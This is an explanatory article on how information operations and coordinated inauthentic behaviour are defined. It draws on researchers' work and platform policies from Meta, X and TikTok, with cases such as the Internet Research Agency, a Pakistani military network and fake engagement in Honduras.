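# Information operations on social media: how they are defined and how they differ from organic discourse

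## What counts as an information operation

An information operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. On social media, operators usually use accounts that hide who controls them. Governments, politicians and commercial firms run such operations. Many writers use "influence operation" to mean the same thing. Researchers contrast these operations with organic discourse, in which people speak for themselves, alone or as members of an openly organised campaign.

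In the best-known case, staff of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Kremlin-affiliated organisation in Saint Petersburg, posed as Americans on several platforms around the 2016 US presidential election. Sheryl Sandberg (2018), then Facebook's chief operating officer, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that her company had linked some 470 fake accounts and Pages (public profiles for a cause or organisation) to the IRA. Between June 2015 and August 2017, these accounts and Pages spent about $100,000 on about 3,500 advertisements, which promoted roughly 120 Pages. The Pages had put out more than 80,000 posts, and the IRA's Instagram accounts about 120,000 more, so unpaid posts outnumbered the ads by more than fifty to one. Facebook calls any unpaid post "organic content", so the term covers the IRA's posts even though they were not organic discourse.

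*Keeping it Authentic* (Swed, Dassanayaka and Volchenkov, 2024) describes the network's characters, who included young Black activists, housewives who defended gun ownership and conservative veterans. They pushed opposing sides on abortion, guns and police violence, while the network as a whole favoured Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton. Each character stayed in role, so an environmentalist promoted the Green Party candidate and did not argue for guns. Citing earlier work by Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, Swed and colleagues report that over half of the output was "camouflage", non-political chat about Mondays and television that made a character believable. They regard the effect on the election result as inconclusive.

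### The basic vocabulary

*Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017) distinguishes misinformation from disinformation by intent. Misinformation is inaccurate information that someone passes on without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is inaccurate or manipulated material that someone spreads on purpose. The same post can be disinformation when a paid operator writes it and misinformation when a reader who believes it shares it with friends. Propaganda is an older, broader term for systematic messaging meant to win an audience over to a cause. It can be true, and it can carry its sponsor's name, as an army recruitment poster does.

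A bot is an account run by software. In everyday speech, a troll is someone who provokes strangers online for amusement, but writers on information operations mostly use the word for a person who runs false accounts as a job. They call an office of such people a troll farm. Weedon and colleagues reported that people rather than software drove most of the false amplification they had seen in information operations on Facebook. A sock puppet is an extra account that its owner passes off as somebody else. Someone might use one to applaud their own posts or, in an example from *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026), to play the other side of an argument. When the invented character has a profile, a history and a voice, researchers call it a persona.

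Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous grassroots support. Swed and colleagues give the example of activists who defend a polluting local factory. The deception fails if the activists do not look local or if they repeat exactly what the factory's owners tell the press.

All of these occur outside information operations too. Bots relay public-health notices, and people open second accounts to parody a rich man.

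### From military doctrine to Facebook

The term "information operations" originated in the US and NATO militaries after the Cold War, according to Low, Fung and colleagues (2024) in *Carthago Delenda Est*. Swed and colleagues quote a definition from the US Government Accountability Office, in which armed forces combine their information capabilities during a military operation to influence, disrupt, corrupt or take over an adversary's decision-making while protecting their own. This definition doesn't mention social media, false identity or lies. It also isn't pejorative, since it describes something one's own side does.

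Even within the US military, the term has changed several times. The Strategy Bridge's *An Extended Discussion on an Important Question* recounts that the Army went from "information operations" to "information engagement" and back, then tried "inform and influence activities" before returning to the original. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, the Marine Corps and the Joint Staff adopted "operations in the information environment" in 2018. Swed and colleagues argue that practice changed as well. Operators had generally targeted narrow groups such as diplomats, military personnel and people who run critical infrastructure, but Russia's campaigns in Ukraine in 2014 and in the United States in 2016 targeted the general population.

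In April 2017 Weedon and colleagues, members of Facebook's security staff, gave the term a civilian sense. They defined information operations as actions that governments or organised non-state actors take "to distort domestic or foreign political sentiment", most often for a strategic or geopolitical end. They wanted to replace "fake news", which people were by then applying to hoaxes, parodies and opinion pieces. They treated false news as a kind of article, which an information operation may or may not use. A publisher who invents stories for advertising money deals in false news, whereas someone who runs an information operation has mainly political motives and often works through older media as well as social platforms. Deliberately coordinated amplification can make a false story part of an operation. Weedon and colleagues had seen operators steal private information, create content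 that might be "false or real", and amplify it through fake accounts.

Facebook then widened its definition. In *Recommended Principles for Regulation or Legislation to Combat Influence Operations*, Nathaniel Gleicher (2020), its head of security policy, urged legislators to adopt a broad definition too. He argued that a law naming particular tactics would probably leave loopholes, because operations look different on each platform and also target journalists and traditional media. Facebook's *Threat Report* of May 2021 contains the wording that later researchers took up, "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". This definition drops the 2017 paper's list of possible actors and replaces "political sentiment" with "public debate". It also requires a strategic goal, which the 2017 paper said operations had only "most frequently".

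This definition is broad. *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, observed that private groups devoted to politics, fitness or beauty products probably contain many posts that fit it, though nobody would mistake the groups for a troll farm. The distinction between an operation and a campaign depends on the verbs "manipulate" and "corrupt", which people readily apply to campaigns they dislike. For removals, Meta uses a narrower category, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which fake accounts must be central to the effort, according to its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022).

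### The definitions side by side

Academics and institutions outside Facebook have also written definitions. In 2019 Kate Starbird, Ahmer Arif and Tom Wilson described "strategic information operations" as attempts to manipulate public opinion and perceptions of events by deliberately altering the information environment. Both states and private actors can make such attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, adopt this definition and treat spreading disinformation as one type of information operation.

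The European Union's diplomatic service uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) for a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that threatens or could harm political processes and values. The actors may be states, non-state groups or their proxies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, bans accounts that use its models for what it calls covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them".

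| Definition | Coordination | Deception | Aim | Who | False content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military usage | Yes, within a military operation | Optional | Affect an adversary's decisions | Armed forces | Optional |
| Facebook, 2017 | Implied by "organized actors" | Optional | Distort political sentiment | Governments or organised groups, foreign or domestic | Optional |
| Facebook, 2021 | Required | Implied at most | Any strategic goal in public debate | Anyone | Optional |
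| Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019 | Not stated | Implied by "manipulate" | Change opinion and how people perceive events | Anyone | Optional |
| EU (FIMI) | Required | Implied by "manipulative" | None stated; harm or the threat of it | Foreign actors and their proxies | Optional |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Not stated | Required: hidden identity or intentions | Sway opinion or political outcomes | Anyone | Optional |

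The definitions differ on some real cases, such as the publication of true claims under false names. OpenAI's 2026 report describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, whose operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One came from the Migration Policy Institute and appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The research was genuine, but the website mixed it with a "sovereignty index" that showed Russia in a good light, which lent the index authority. A fact-checker who tested the articles' claims one by one could have passed nearly all of them. Every definition in the table except the military one covers this case.

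Definitions differ on whether lies that a state broadcaster tells under its own logo count as an information operation. OpenAI's definition excludes them, unless one argues that the broadcaster is hiding its intentions. Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour also excludes them, because no fake account is involved. Facebook's broad 2021 definition includes them. The company counted overt efforts by state-controlled media among the forms of influence operations and added that their messages "may or may not be false". FIMI can cover them when the broadcaster is foreign and its conduct is manipulative and coordinated.

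Definitions also differ on whether they include domestic operations. In one of the first that researchers documented, staff of South Korea's intelligence service posed as ordinary citizens online around the 2012 presidential election. A definition restricted to foreign actors excludes this operation. *The Insiders Know How Covert Foreign Malign Influence Works. You Should Too* (Kedian, 2026) uses an American term with the same restriction, "covert foreign malign influence". According to USC's (2021) summary of Facebook's findings, locals ran about half of the operations that the company had removed since 2017, in countries including Brazil, India, Honduras and the United Kingdom.

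*Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) counts both foreign and domestic campaigns. It lists 76 foreign efforts against 30 countries from 2013 through 2019 and 20 in which governments targeted their own citizens. Its definition requires a state, or the ruling party in an autocracy, to be behind the campaign, so it would exclude fake accounts that a marketing firm runs for an opposition candidate.

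Some definitions also depend on whose side the operator is on. *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, from the NATO-accredited strategic communications centre (NATO StratCom COE), describes deliberate attempts at deception by illegitimate means available to "hostile actors". Low and colleagues cite a 2022 investigation by the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which found hundreds of accounts that had conducted covert pro-Western operations over five years. Judged by what the operators did, these operations belong in the same class as the IRA's, but a definition based on hostility makes them easy to leave out.

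### Why the content need not be false

None of the definitions in the table requires the content to be false. One reason is that operators also use true information. Weedon and colleagues reported that during the 2016 campaign, operators created personas to draw attention to information stolen from email accounts and other sources, and thought that campaigns built on stolen material could be especially effective at drawing engagement. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that the IRA's groups on Black Lives Matter were full of sincere posts by real supporters of the movement.

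An information operation can also deceive people without posting false claims. Malkamäki and colleagues argue that coordinated accounts can distort how popular or legitimate a view appears without altering any of the content. If one office runs a thousand accounts and each posts that it opposes a new tax, no post contains a claim that a fact-checker could refute, but together they falsely suggest that a thousand people oppose the tax. Much political speech is also opinion, which Low and colleagues treat as having no clear division into true and false.

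Platforms also have a practical reason to focus on behaviour rather than content. Meta's investigators do so regardless of who is behind a network or what its members post, and Facebook's staff described the same approach in 2017. An investigator can establish that one team controls forty accounts without ruling on the politics of their posts. The company therefore doesn't have to judge what is true in other countries' elections, at least for this class of removal. But the rule doesn't cover a falsehood that a prominent politician posts openly, no matter how many people it reaches.

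### Have the terms been sorted out?

Wanless and Pamment (2019), in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, reviewed the terms that industry, government and the media used for these activities. They found no common terminology, thought many of the existing definitions were problematic for developing policy, and argued for a broader definition. Low and colleagues note that different writers have described the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica as conducting psychological operations, information operations or influence operations, and that some researchers switch between the terms within a single document.

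*What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl et al., 2023), a later paper co-written by Wanless, defines influence operations as organised attempts to affect an audience or an outcome toward a specific aim. This covers fast-food billboards and government polio vaccination drives, so the paper treats the term as neutral. To be acceptable in a democracy, an operation must pass three tests. The audience must be able to see who is behind it, its content must be accurate and complete, and it must urge the audience towards something peaceable rather than towards violence and hatred. True information from a hidden source fails, and so do falsehoods from an open source, such as a state broadcaster, which definitions based on covertness miss.

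Yadav and colleagues tried the tests on the US government's campaign for the invasion of Iraq. It failed on origins because, among other things, the US military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to print stories that American troops had written. It failed on content because of the claims about weapons of mass destruction. They declined to call those claims disinformation, since it was unclear whether the officials knew they were untrue, but a test of accuracy does not depend on what the officials knew. A weakness of the scheme is that someone must decide what counts as accurate and complete, a decision that platforms avoided by looking at behaviour.

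Malkamäki and colleagues prefer to grade how confident they are that an activity is what they call strategic misrepresentation. They ask whether the content is careless with evidence, whether the actors are inauthentic, whether the accounts coordinate, and whether all this happens without disclosure. A conspiracist who posts pseudo-science under their own name is unlikely to qualify, but a community that covertly rigs another community's online poll is likely to, even if nobody posts anything false. Coordination combined with concealment matters most, which brings their approach close to the usual idea of an information operation.

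So there is now fair agreement that false content is neither necessary nor sufficient. There is much less on whether an open campaign can qualify or whether the actor must be foreign, and the newest papers still bring new terms with them. Researchers who build detection tools have mostly needed something workable. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, took Facebook's 2021 wording, placed the debate "within a target audience", and described the campaigns as deceptive and orchestrated, which restores the condition that Facebook had left implicit. They then broke an operation down into six elements:

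- Domains: the subject area, which in most cases is politics.
- Goals: what the operators want, such as advancing a political narrative, boosting or attacking a government, or spreading propaganda.
- Targets: the audience they try to manipulate, from a small group to a whole geopolitical region.
- Tactics: their methods, from simple spamming to impersonating politicians.
- Platforms: the online services they use, sometimes several at once.
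- Users: the accounts that take part, few or many, which people or software may run and which may be fake or hijacked.

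## How platforms define coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Meta removes information operations from Facebook and Instagram under the category of coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), the more serious form of what it calls inauthentic behaviour. *Inauthentic Behavior*, a page of Meta's Community Standards, describes the broader offence as complex deception by a network of fake "assets" controlled by the same person or people. Assets are accounts, Pages, Groups and anything else a user can set up on Meta's services. The network must aim to deceive Meta or its users, or to get round Meta's other rules. Inauthentic behaviour becomes CIB when it is "particularly sophisticated", when false identities are central to the operation, and when the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic.

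The page does not define "sophisticated", "central" or "false identities". Meta's reports on the networks it has removed are the best guide to how its investigators interpret these terms.

### What investigators have to show

The accounts must be connected, and investigators look for links in the technical traces that operators leave and in what the accounts do. In its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Meta linked Iranian websites and fake journalists going back to 2013, partly because the operators kept using one small Iranian hosting provider and reused the same web-analytics tags. In early 2024 many of the sites moved to new servers at the same time, apparently to avoid being tracked, which made it clearer that they were connected.

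When operators share no equipment, investigators rely on behaviour. The same report covers freelance social media managers in Mali, Nigeria, Senegal and other African countries who ran Pages for clients who were probably in Russia. The freelancers worked separately, but they ran the same or nearly the same advertisements, often within two days of one another, and disguised words in the same way, writing "fr@nce" and "4ng0la". Meta concluded that they probably took their orders outside its platform. This case stretches the rule a little, because the rule requires the same people to control the network, and here the sponsor seems to have controlled the message while the freelancers controlled the accounts.

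Investigators must also find that false identities are central to the operation, which in practice means examining what the fake accounts do. In a network that Meta attributes to Pakistan's military, fake accounts ran the Pages, bought the advertisements and amplified the posts, so the operation could not have existed without them.

Evidence of adversarial methods is more varied. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who hid their location behind proxy servers and registered accounts with phone numbers from the countries where their personas supposedly lived. Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network opened some of its Pages months ahead, posted legitimate news on them, and renamed them all at once just before the campaign began. A Chinese network aimed at Taiwan paid for some of its advertisements in Taiwan dollars, which Meta thought was probably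 meant to make the network look more legitimate.

Under the rule, an attempt to either "evade detection" or "appear authentic" is enough. Every false identity is an attempt to appear authentic, so an operation that depends on false identities will nearly always meet this condition as well, which means it does little to narrow the category. The word "sophisticated" could narrow it, but Meta has applied the rule to some very small efforts. One Russian network aimed at Moldova had five Facebook accounts, two Pages and three Groups, with about 146 accounts following its Pages, and spent around $24 on advertisements. The definition does not include reach, and the same rule covered an Israeli influence-for-hire operation with 1,044 Instagram accounts and about 248,000 followers on Instagram.

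### What happens to the network

Meta removes the fake accounts, Pages and Groups directly involved, along with any advertisements, and watches for operators who come back. If the operators created, ran or infiltrated a community that represents real people who took no part in the deception, Meta now says it may remove the operators and leave the community in place. This matters for communities like the Internet Research Agency's Black Lives Matter groups, which had many sincere members. The earlier policy, which Gleicher described in October 2019 in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, was harsher. Facebook would remove all the accounts, Pages and Groups directly involved in a CIB campaign, including authentic ones.

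Meta publishes its findings "whenever possible", and since December 2025 it has done so in a twice-yearly report. It also posts technical indicators, such as the operators' web domains, for other investigators to use. Vetted researchers can access the removed public posts through an archive.

Penalties are lighter for milder deception. Gleicher's 2020 post *Inauthentic Behavior Report* listed warnings and reduced distribution as well as removal. He was referring to people who boost content for money, such as foreign spammers who used American political disputes to draw readers to websites full of advertisements. They can look like a political operation at first glance, but in 2020 they were distinguished by their motive. The spammers wanted clicks, while CIB was typically meant to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal.

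### How the wording changed

The definition no longer includes that difference. The change log on Meta's policy page keeps earlier versions, three of which show the main changes.

| Version | What must be fake | Other conditions for CIB | Separate offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Accounts, which must be central | Several assets acting in concert to mislead | "Foreign or Government Interference": CIB on behalf of either |
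| Later revision, in force until December 2025 | Accounts, which must be central | Adversarial methods; a variety of techniques serving strategic objectives; a primary aim of manipulating public debate | Foreign interference; government interference |
| Since December 2025 | Identities, which must be central | Adversarial methods | Foreign interference |

Meta announced the last change in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, dated 11 December 2025. It said it was simplifying its rules on inauthentic behaviour and CIB, and that it wanted communities that operators had targeted or co-opted to be able to stay on its platforms. The current rules are simpler and let those communities stay. Meta gave no other reason for the changes.

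The move from fake accounts to false identities probably matters most. The African freelancers did not fit the older wording easily, because they used their own accounts to run Pages that posed as local news outlets, and Meta believes that most of them did not know who was ultimately paying. Meta explained its finding that they had broken its CIB rule by citing their attempts to dodge its checks on political advertising and the fake accounts they used to come back after a first removal. Under the current wording, a sham news outlet is itself a false identity, so a network of such outlets could qualify as CIB from the first day, even if every account behind it belonged to a real person using their own name. This is an inference from the text, and Meta has not published a case decided on that basis.

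Removing the aim of manipulating public debate from the definition makes it broader on paper. Investigators no longer need to establish why a network exists, so Meta avoids disputes over purpose in mixed cases, such as a Polish network that favoured the Law and Justice party while its operators also promoted their own personal profiles. Read literally, the definition now also covers romance scammers who use stolen photographs and proxy servers, but Meta hasn't used it that way. Its August 2026 report describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used engagement bait to find targets for gift-card fraud, and lists it under fraud and scams. All the networks in the CIB chapter are influence operations. Investigators still apply the old limit in practice, but users can't learn that from the rule alone.

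The rule became narrower in other respects. The earlier text also barred the use of fake assets to mislead people about the popularity of content or about who owned or controlled an asset. It named several techniques, including "Inauthentic Engagement", the use of a connected network to deliver large quantities of fake engagement. The current text omits the techniques and both of these prohibitions. It bars only deceit about the identity or origin of an audience or of the entity that someone represents. Inventing a crowd of supporters may still count as deceit about an audience, but this page no longer explicitly prohibits faking popularity.

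### Foreign operators, governments and ideology

The rule lists foreign interference separately, but defines it as CIB whose operators are in a different country from the audience they target. The 2019 version was based on the sponsor instead and covered CIB "on behalf of" a foreign or government actor. The two definitions can classify the same operation differently. If a sponsor in Moscow pays a man in Cameroon to deceive Cameroonians, the operation is foreign based on its sponsor but arguably domestic based on the location of the person running the accounts. Exiles present the reverse problem because they count as foreign operators whatever their loyalties. For example, Meta removed a network that targeted Azerbaijan and attributed it to Azerbaijanis living in Iran and Germany.

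In 2019 the label also brought a heavier penalty. Gleicher promised the broadest enforcement against foreign and government operations, including removing every property on the platform connected to the people and organisations behind them and announcing the removal at the time. He was especially worried about governments that targeted their own citizens, because they could combine deception with the real-world power of a state. The current page sets out no special penalty for foreign interference, and government interference no longer appears on it.

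Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that the company removed in the last quarter of 2025 and attributed to Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR), the media wing of Pakistan's armed forces. The network targeted a domestic audience. Its operators posed as journalists, activists and ordinary people from Balochistan, a province with a long separatist insurgency, and used stolen pictures of people in regional dress. They praised Balochi culture and shared Balochi flags as a way to promote national unity and the central government. The operation centred on a blog named "The Balochistan Diaries", which had its own website and was also on X and YouTube.

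The operators used generative AI throughout to help pick targets, write comments and articles in English and Urdu, and produce video interviews with photorealistic but fictitious journalists. The network was small, with 23 Facebook accounts, eight Pages and 14 Instagram accounts. About 64,000 accounts followed the Pages and about 5,000 followed the Instagram accounts. The operators spent around $3,000 on advertisements, mostly in Pakistani rupees. Meta began its investigation with information from another company in the industry.

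Meta identifies no false statement in the posts. Its case rests on who the authors pretended to be. The report stresses that the CIB policy applies equally to domestic and foreign operations, and the removal bears that out. Still, the response was milder than the one Gleicher had promised in 2019. The report mentions no action against ISPR's own official presence, and Meta published the case in March 2026, months after the removal. (It had already moved to periodic reports for most cases years earlier, so the delay isn't a result of the new wording.)

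Meta had already accused the same organisation in April 2019, when Facebook's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Spam From India and Pakistan* (2019) announced the removal of 103 Pages, Groups and accounts that the company linked to ISPR employees. They included military fan Pages and Kashmir community Pages, and often posted about India's government and army. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined the Pages in *Pakistan Army's Covert Social Network* and found that the content fitted ISPR's usual conduct, but that public evidence could not fully prove the link. Outsiders face the same difficulty with the 2025 network, since Meta has not published what ties it to the military. Meta did not need that link to remove the network. Under the current rule, once investigators have shown that accounts work together under false identities, the sponsor's identity matters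 only if the operators are abroad.

Meta says that it enforces these rules "agnostic of content or ideology"; the words "or ideology" are new since December 2025. It has removed networks on opposing sides. The August 2026 report covers several Russian networks that attacked Ukraine's government, as well as a network run by a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, which argued in ten countries for supporting Ukraine's military and tried to undercut politicians it considered pro-Russian. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) reported earlier removals of networks linked to governments or ruling parties in Cuba, Serbia and Bolivia.

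Such a list is good evidence that Meta does not spare one camp altogether, but weaker evidence that it is even-handed, because nobody outside the company knows where its investigators looked or how many networks they missed. Of the networks that Meta has exposed since it began reporting, 53 came from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. Those numbers reflect both how much those countries do and how closely Meta watches them. The policy page itself also contains an exception, which bars governments that have imposed lasting blocks on social media from using their official accounts to deny an unlawful attack on another state. That rule concerns what these governments say under their own names and does not depend on deception about identity.

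### The rules on other platforms

X does not treat CIB as a separate, more serious category of violation. X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans fake personas that people use to deceive or disrupt, and "coordinated inauthentic activity that artificially influences conversations". Under the second ban, a user may run up to ten accounts for different purposes, such as a personal account and several for hobbies, but may not use them to boost the same hashtag, vote in the same poll or post near-identical content. The policy allows posting the same thing in another language and "authentically coordinating with others" to support or oppose a cause. The bans apply whether or not the aim is political, and penalties range from a request to solve a puzzle to permanent suspension. Someone who breaks the rule with several accounts may be able to choose one to keep.

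X's Authenticity policy merged older rules on spam, impersonation and similar matters without changing their language, according to its *California Terms of Service Report H2 2024*. The company has no separate rule on foreign operations. In its *California Terms of Service Report Q4 2023*, filed with the state, X acknowledged that its terms of service did not define foreign political interference.

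TikTok's definition is closer to the ordinary idea of an information operation. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) bans covert influence operations, defined as attempts to sway public opinion while misleading its systems or users about an account's "identity, origin, operating location, popularity, or purpose". *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* (Pegum, 2024) still listed covert influence operations alongside spam and impersonation in December 2024. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, a later revision of TikTok's guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026, so the 2023 wording may be out of date.

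The 2023 definition refers to "the account", in the singular, so by its wording one person with one account could run a covert influence operation. In practice, TikTok looks for networks. In its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* for the third quarter of 2022, TikTok explained that its investigators assess links between accounts and techniques to decide whether people are working together to mislead. Like Meta, it acts against domestic operations. The Boston Globe (2024) reported that most of the covert operations TikTok disclosed in early 2024 came from the same country as their audience.

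Google's public record consists largely of short entries about removals. Its *TAG Bulletin* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, gives the number of YouTube channels in each campaign, the languages, any country link and whom the content criticised. An entry in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) records that Google terminated 40 channels that shared Bengali content supporting Bangladesh's government. The entry shows which side the channels took but not how they deceived anyone, which is nearly the reverse of Meta's practice. Reddit starts from a different premise because most of its users are pseudonymous. Its 2020 content policy lets people post without their real names and bans misleading impersonation and "content manipulation", which includes spam and rigged voting.

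These differences matter when the same people work on several platforms at once, as the Pakistani network did. The table shows how three rules, as worded, apply to some simple cases. It uses the 2023 text of TikTok's rule.

| Case | Meta | X | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local freelancers use their own accounts to run sham news outlets for a hidden foreign client | CIB, if investigators can connect the outlets | Deceptive profiles, under the ban on fake personas | Covert influence operation |
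| A foreign agent runs a single account as an invented local nurse and argues about an election | Not CIB, which needs a network | Fake persona | Covert influence operation |
| A politician buys likes for truthful posts under their own name | Unclear since December 2025 | Engagement spam | Fake engagement; TikTok removes the likes |
| A user likes the same posts from two of their own accounts | Not CIB | Banned | Allowed unless deceptive |

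An account that falls outside Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour may still break the company's other rules, such as those on spam or misrepresentation. However, it will not normally get the same attention from specialist investigators or appear in a public report.

### Fake engagement in Honduras

Sophie Zhang was a data scientist at Facebook who worked on fake engagement, meaning likes, shares and comments that don't come from real supporters. In 2018 she found that an administrator of the official Page of Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras, also controlled hundreds of other Pages. These Pages were made to look like ordinary people, and they liked and commented on the president's posts. Facebook dismissed Zhang in September 2020, and in April 2021 the Guardian published her account of several governments and parties that had used fake engagement in their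 own countries.

Facebook allowed each person one account but any number of Pages. The Honduran supporters were Pages, so they did not count as fake accounts under this rule. They were used to make a politician look popular, while Facebook's specialists in information operations concentrated on networks of fake accounts. Zhang says she pressed the matter for about eleven months before the company acted in July 2019. Facebook then announced the removal as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and Meta (2026) still includes it under that name in its list of disruptions.

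Three months later, Gleicher wrote that fake engagement that did not depend mainly on fake accounts was ordinary inauthentic behaviour, which Facebook would act against only under internally approved protocols. In the same post he called a government's operations against its own citizens "particularly egregious", but only if they qualified as CIB. A president's staff could therefore deceive the president's own voters and stay in the lower category if they did not rely mainly on fake accounts.

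A Facebook spokeswoman told the Guardian that the company fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's description of its priorities. By then it had taken down more than 100 networks for CIB, about half of them domestic, and it was also dealing with spam and fake engagement. These figures show that Facebook did not ignore domestic operations, but they don't explain the delay in Honduras. The count of CIB removals also leaves out any cases that the company had put in a different category.

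The present wording would be easier to apply to the Honduran Pages, because a Page that poses as a person is a false identity whether or not Meta counts it as an account. But the rule stopped mentioning popularity in December 2025, so it would be harder than before to apply to a president who paid real people for the same number of likes under their own names.

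## Where organised political speech ends and deception begins

Parties, unions and protest movements routinely write slogans, agree on a day and ask supporters to post together, so a rule against coordination alone would ban most organised politics. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, treat coordination and inauthenticity as separate properties that often occur together. Activists usually coordinate authentically, while someone who runs one fake account to mislead people is inauthentic but coordinates with nobody.

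| | No false identity | False identity |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting alone** | A lone pseudonymous critic: the owner of the X account FoiaFan, who attacks US officials without giving a name | A lone impostor: Tom MacMaster, an American in Scotland who blogged in 2011 as "Amina", a gay woman in Damascus |
| **Acting together by plan** | A union's hashtag day: Britain's Trades Union Congress asks members to post under #HeartUnions in the same week | A troll farm: Internet Research Agency staff who posed as Americans in 2016 |

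Someone who reads FoiaFan knows that the author is withholding a name. Malkamäki and colleagues say that anonymous authors misrepresent themselves only if they pretend to be somebody they are not, and that people under totalitarian governments may have good reason to hide. MacMaster pretended to be Amina. When he confessed, he defended the blog, saying that its facts about Syria were true although the narrator was invented. Syrian activists were still angry, because readers had trusted Amina as a witness and some had campaigned for her release after a post reported that armed men had seized her.

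Even if a union's members all post exactly the same words, readers can correctly conclude that many members support the union, whereas drawing the same kind of conclusion from the Internet Research Agency's posts would be a mistake.

Software has trouble telling organised political speech from deception. Nizzoli and colleagues report that, when Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested earlier network measures of coordination, the measures could not separate activists and fan communities from inauthentic networks. Nizzoli and colleagues' own method measures how similar accounts are and does not assess whether they are authentic. They applied it to 11 million tweets from the month before Britain's 2019 election. Many carried party slogans such as #VoteLabour or #BackBoris, so ordinary campaigners would probably look highly coordinated. People can also post similar content without planning to,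 which is a statistical problem when measuring coordination.

### Deception about the speaker, and the case for anonymity

The usual argument against false identities is that readers treat a speaker's identity as evidence. They use it to judge what the speaker could know and stands to gain, and how many people hold a view. A false identity makes that evidence unreliable even if every sentence posted under it is accurate.

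This argument has to allow for anonymity, which has a long history in politics. The leading American case is McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some without her name, and the state fined her $100 under a law that banned unsigned campaign literature. The Supreme Court ruled for her by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens, for the majority, described anonymity as a shield against the tyranny of the majority and wrote that authors may fear retaliation or may want readers to judge the argument without knowing who made it. Ohio said that it needed the law to prevent fraud. The Court answered that the state could punish fraud directly, and that the ban also covered leaflets that were neither false nor misleading.

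The unsigned leaflets in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission purported to come from "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", but McIntyre had acted alone except for some help from her son and a friend. Under a strict identity test, the plural name would count as minor astroturfing. The Court also cited the Federalist Papers, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in coordination under the single name "Publius" to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, although Madison was a Virginian.

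These cases differ from a troll farm partly in scale. Justice Ginsburg wrote in her McIntyre concurrence that the state might still require speakers to identify themselves in other, larger circumstances, and in Citizens United (2010) the Court upheld disclosure rules for election spending. The First Amendment also limits governments, not private platforms, which can require real names. McIntyre therefore gives reasons to protect anonymous speech but does not stop Meta from removing fake accounts.

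The decision does suggest a sensible place for the line, between withholding a name and inventing an identity. Readers can discount a text they know is anonymous, but not if the author poses as a made-up nurse or crowd.

### Speakers who hide who pays them

The table has no category for real people who post under their own names without disclosing that they are paid. This is the central issue in several American cases, and platforms have handled those cases differently.

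On 21 February 2020, Twitter began suspending 70 accounts that had posted identical messages supporting Michael Bloomberg, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. Some suspensions were permanent, while other owners could return once they had shown that they controlled their accounts (Hussain and Bercovici, 2020, *Twitter is suspending 70 pro-Bloomberg accounts, citing 'platform manipulation'*). The Wall Street Journal had revealed days earlier that the campaign had hired 500 people to post for him regularly, according to DW's *Twitter suspends Bloomberg supporters ahead of Nevada caucus* (2020). The Columbia Journalism Review reported that they were paid $2,500 a month.

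The Bloomberg campaign's deputy field organisers were real people, and they were plainly coordinating. The evidence on whether they disclosed their role is mixed. Frenkel and Alba, in the New York Times, quoted a campaign statement that it asked all of them to identify themselves on social media as working for Bloomberg, but the statement doesn't show how many complied.

Twitter's decision did not depend on whether people had misrepresented who they were. Deccan Herald's *Twitter suspends group of 70 pro-Bloomberg accounts over platform manipulation* quotes the rule, which covered "coordinating with or compensating others to engage in artificial engagement or amplification", even where each person used a single account. Facebook, by contrast, allowed paid posts for Bloomberg if the people posting them labelled them as advertisements. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the company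 reserved the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for campaigns in which people pretend to be other people, so it treated paid praise as advertising even when it was insincere. Yet Facebook would not add these posts to its public library of political advertisements, so outsiders could not look up who was paying for what.

The Bloomberg organisers therefore passed Facebook's test but failed Twitter's, which was stricter. Twitter's test is hard to apply evenly, since a party that pays its press officers to repeat a slogan is also paying for amplification.

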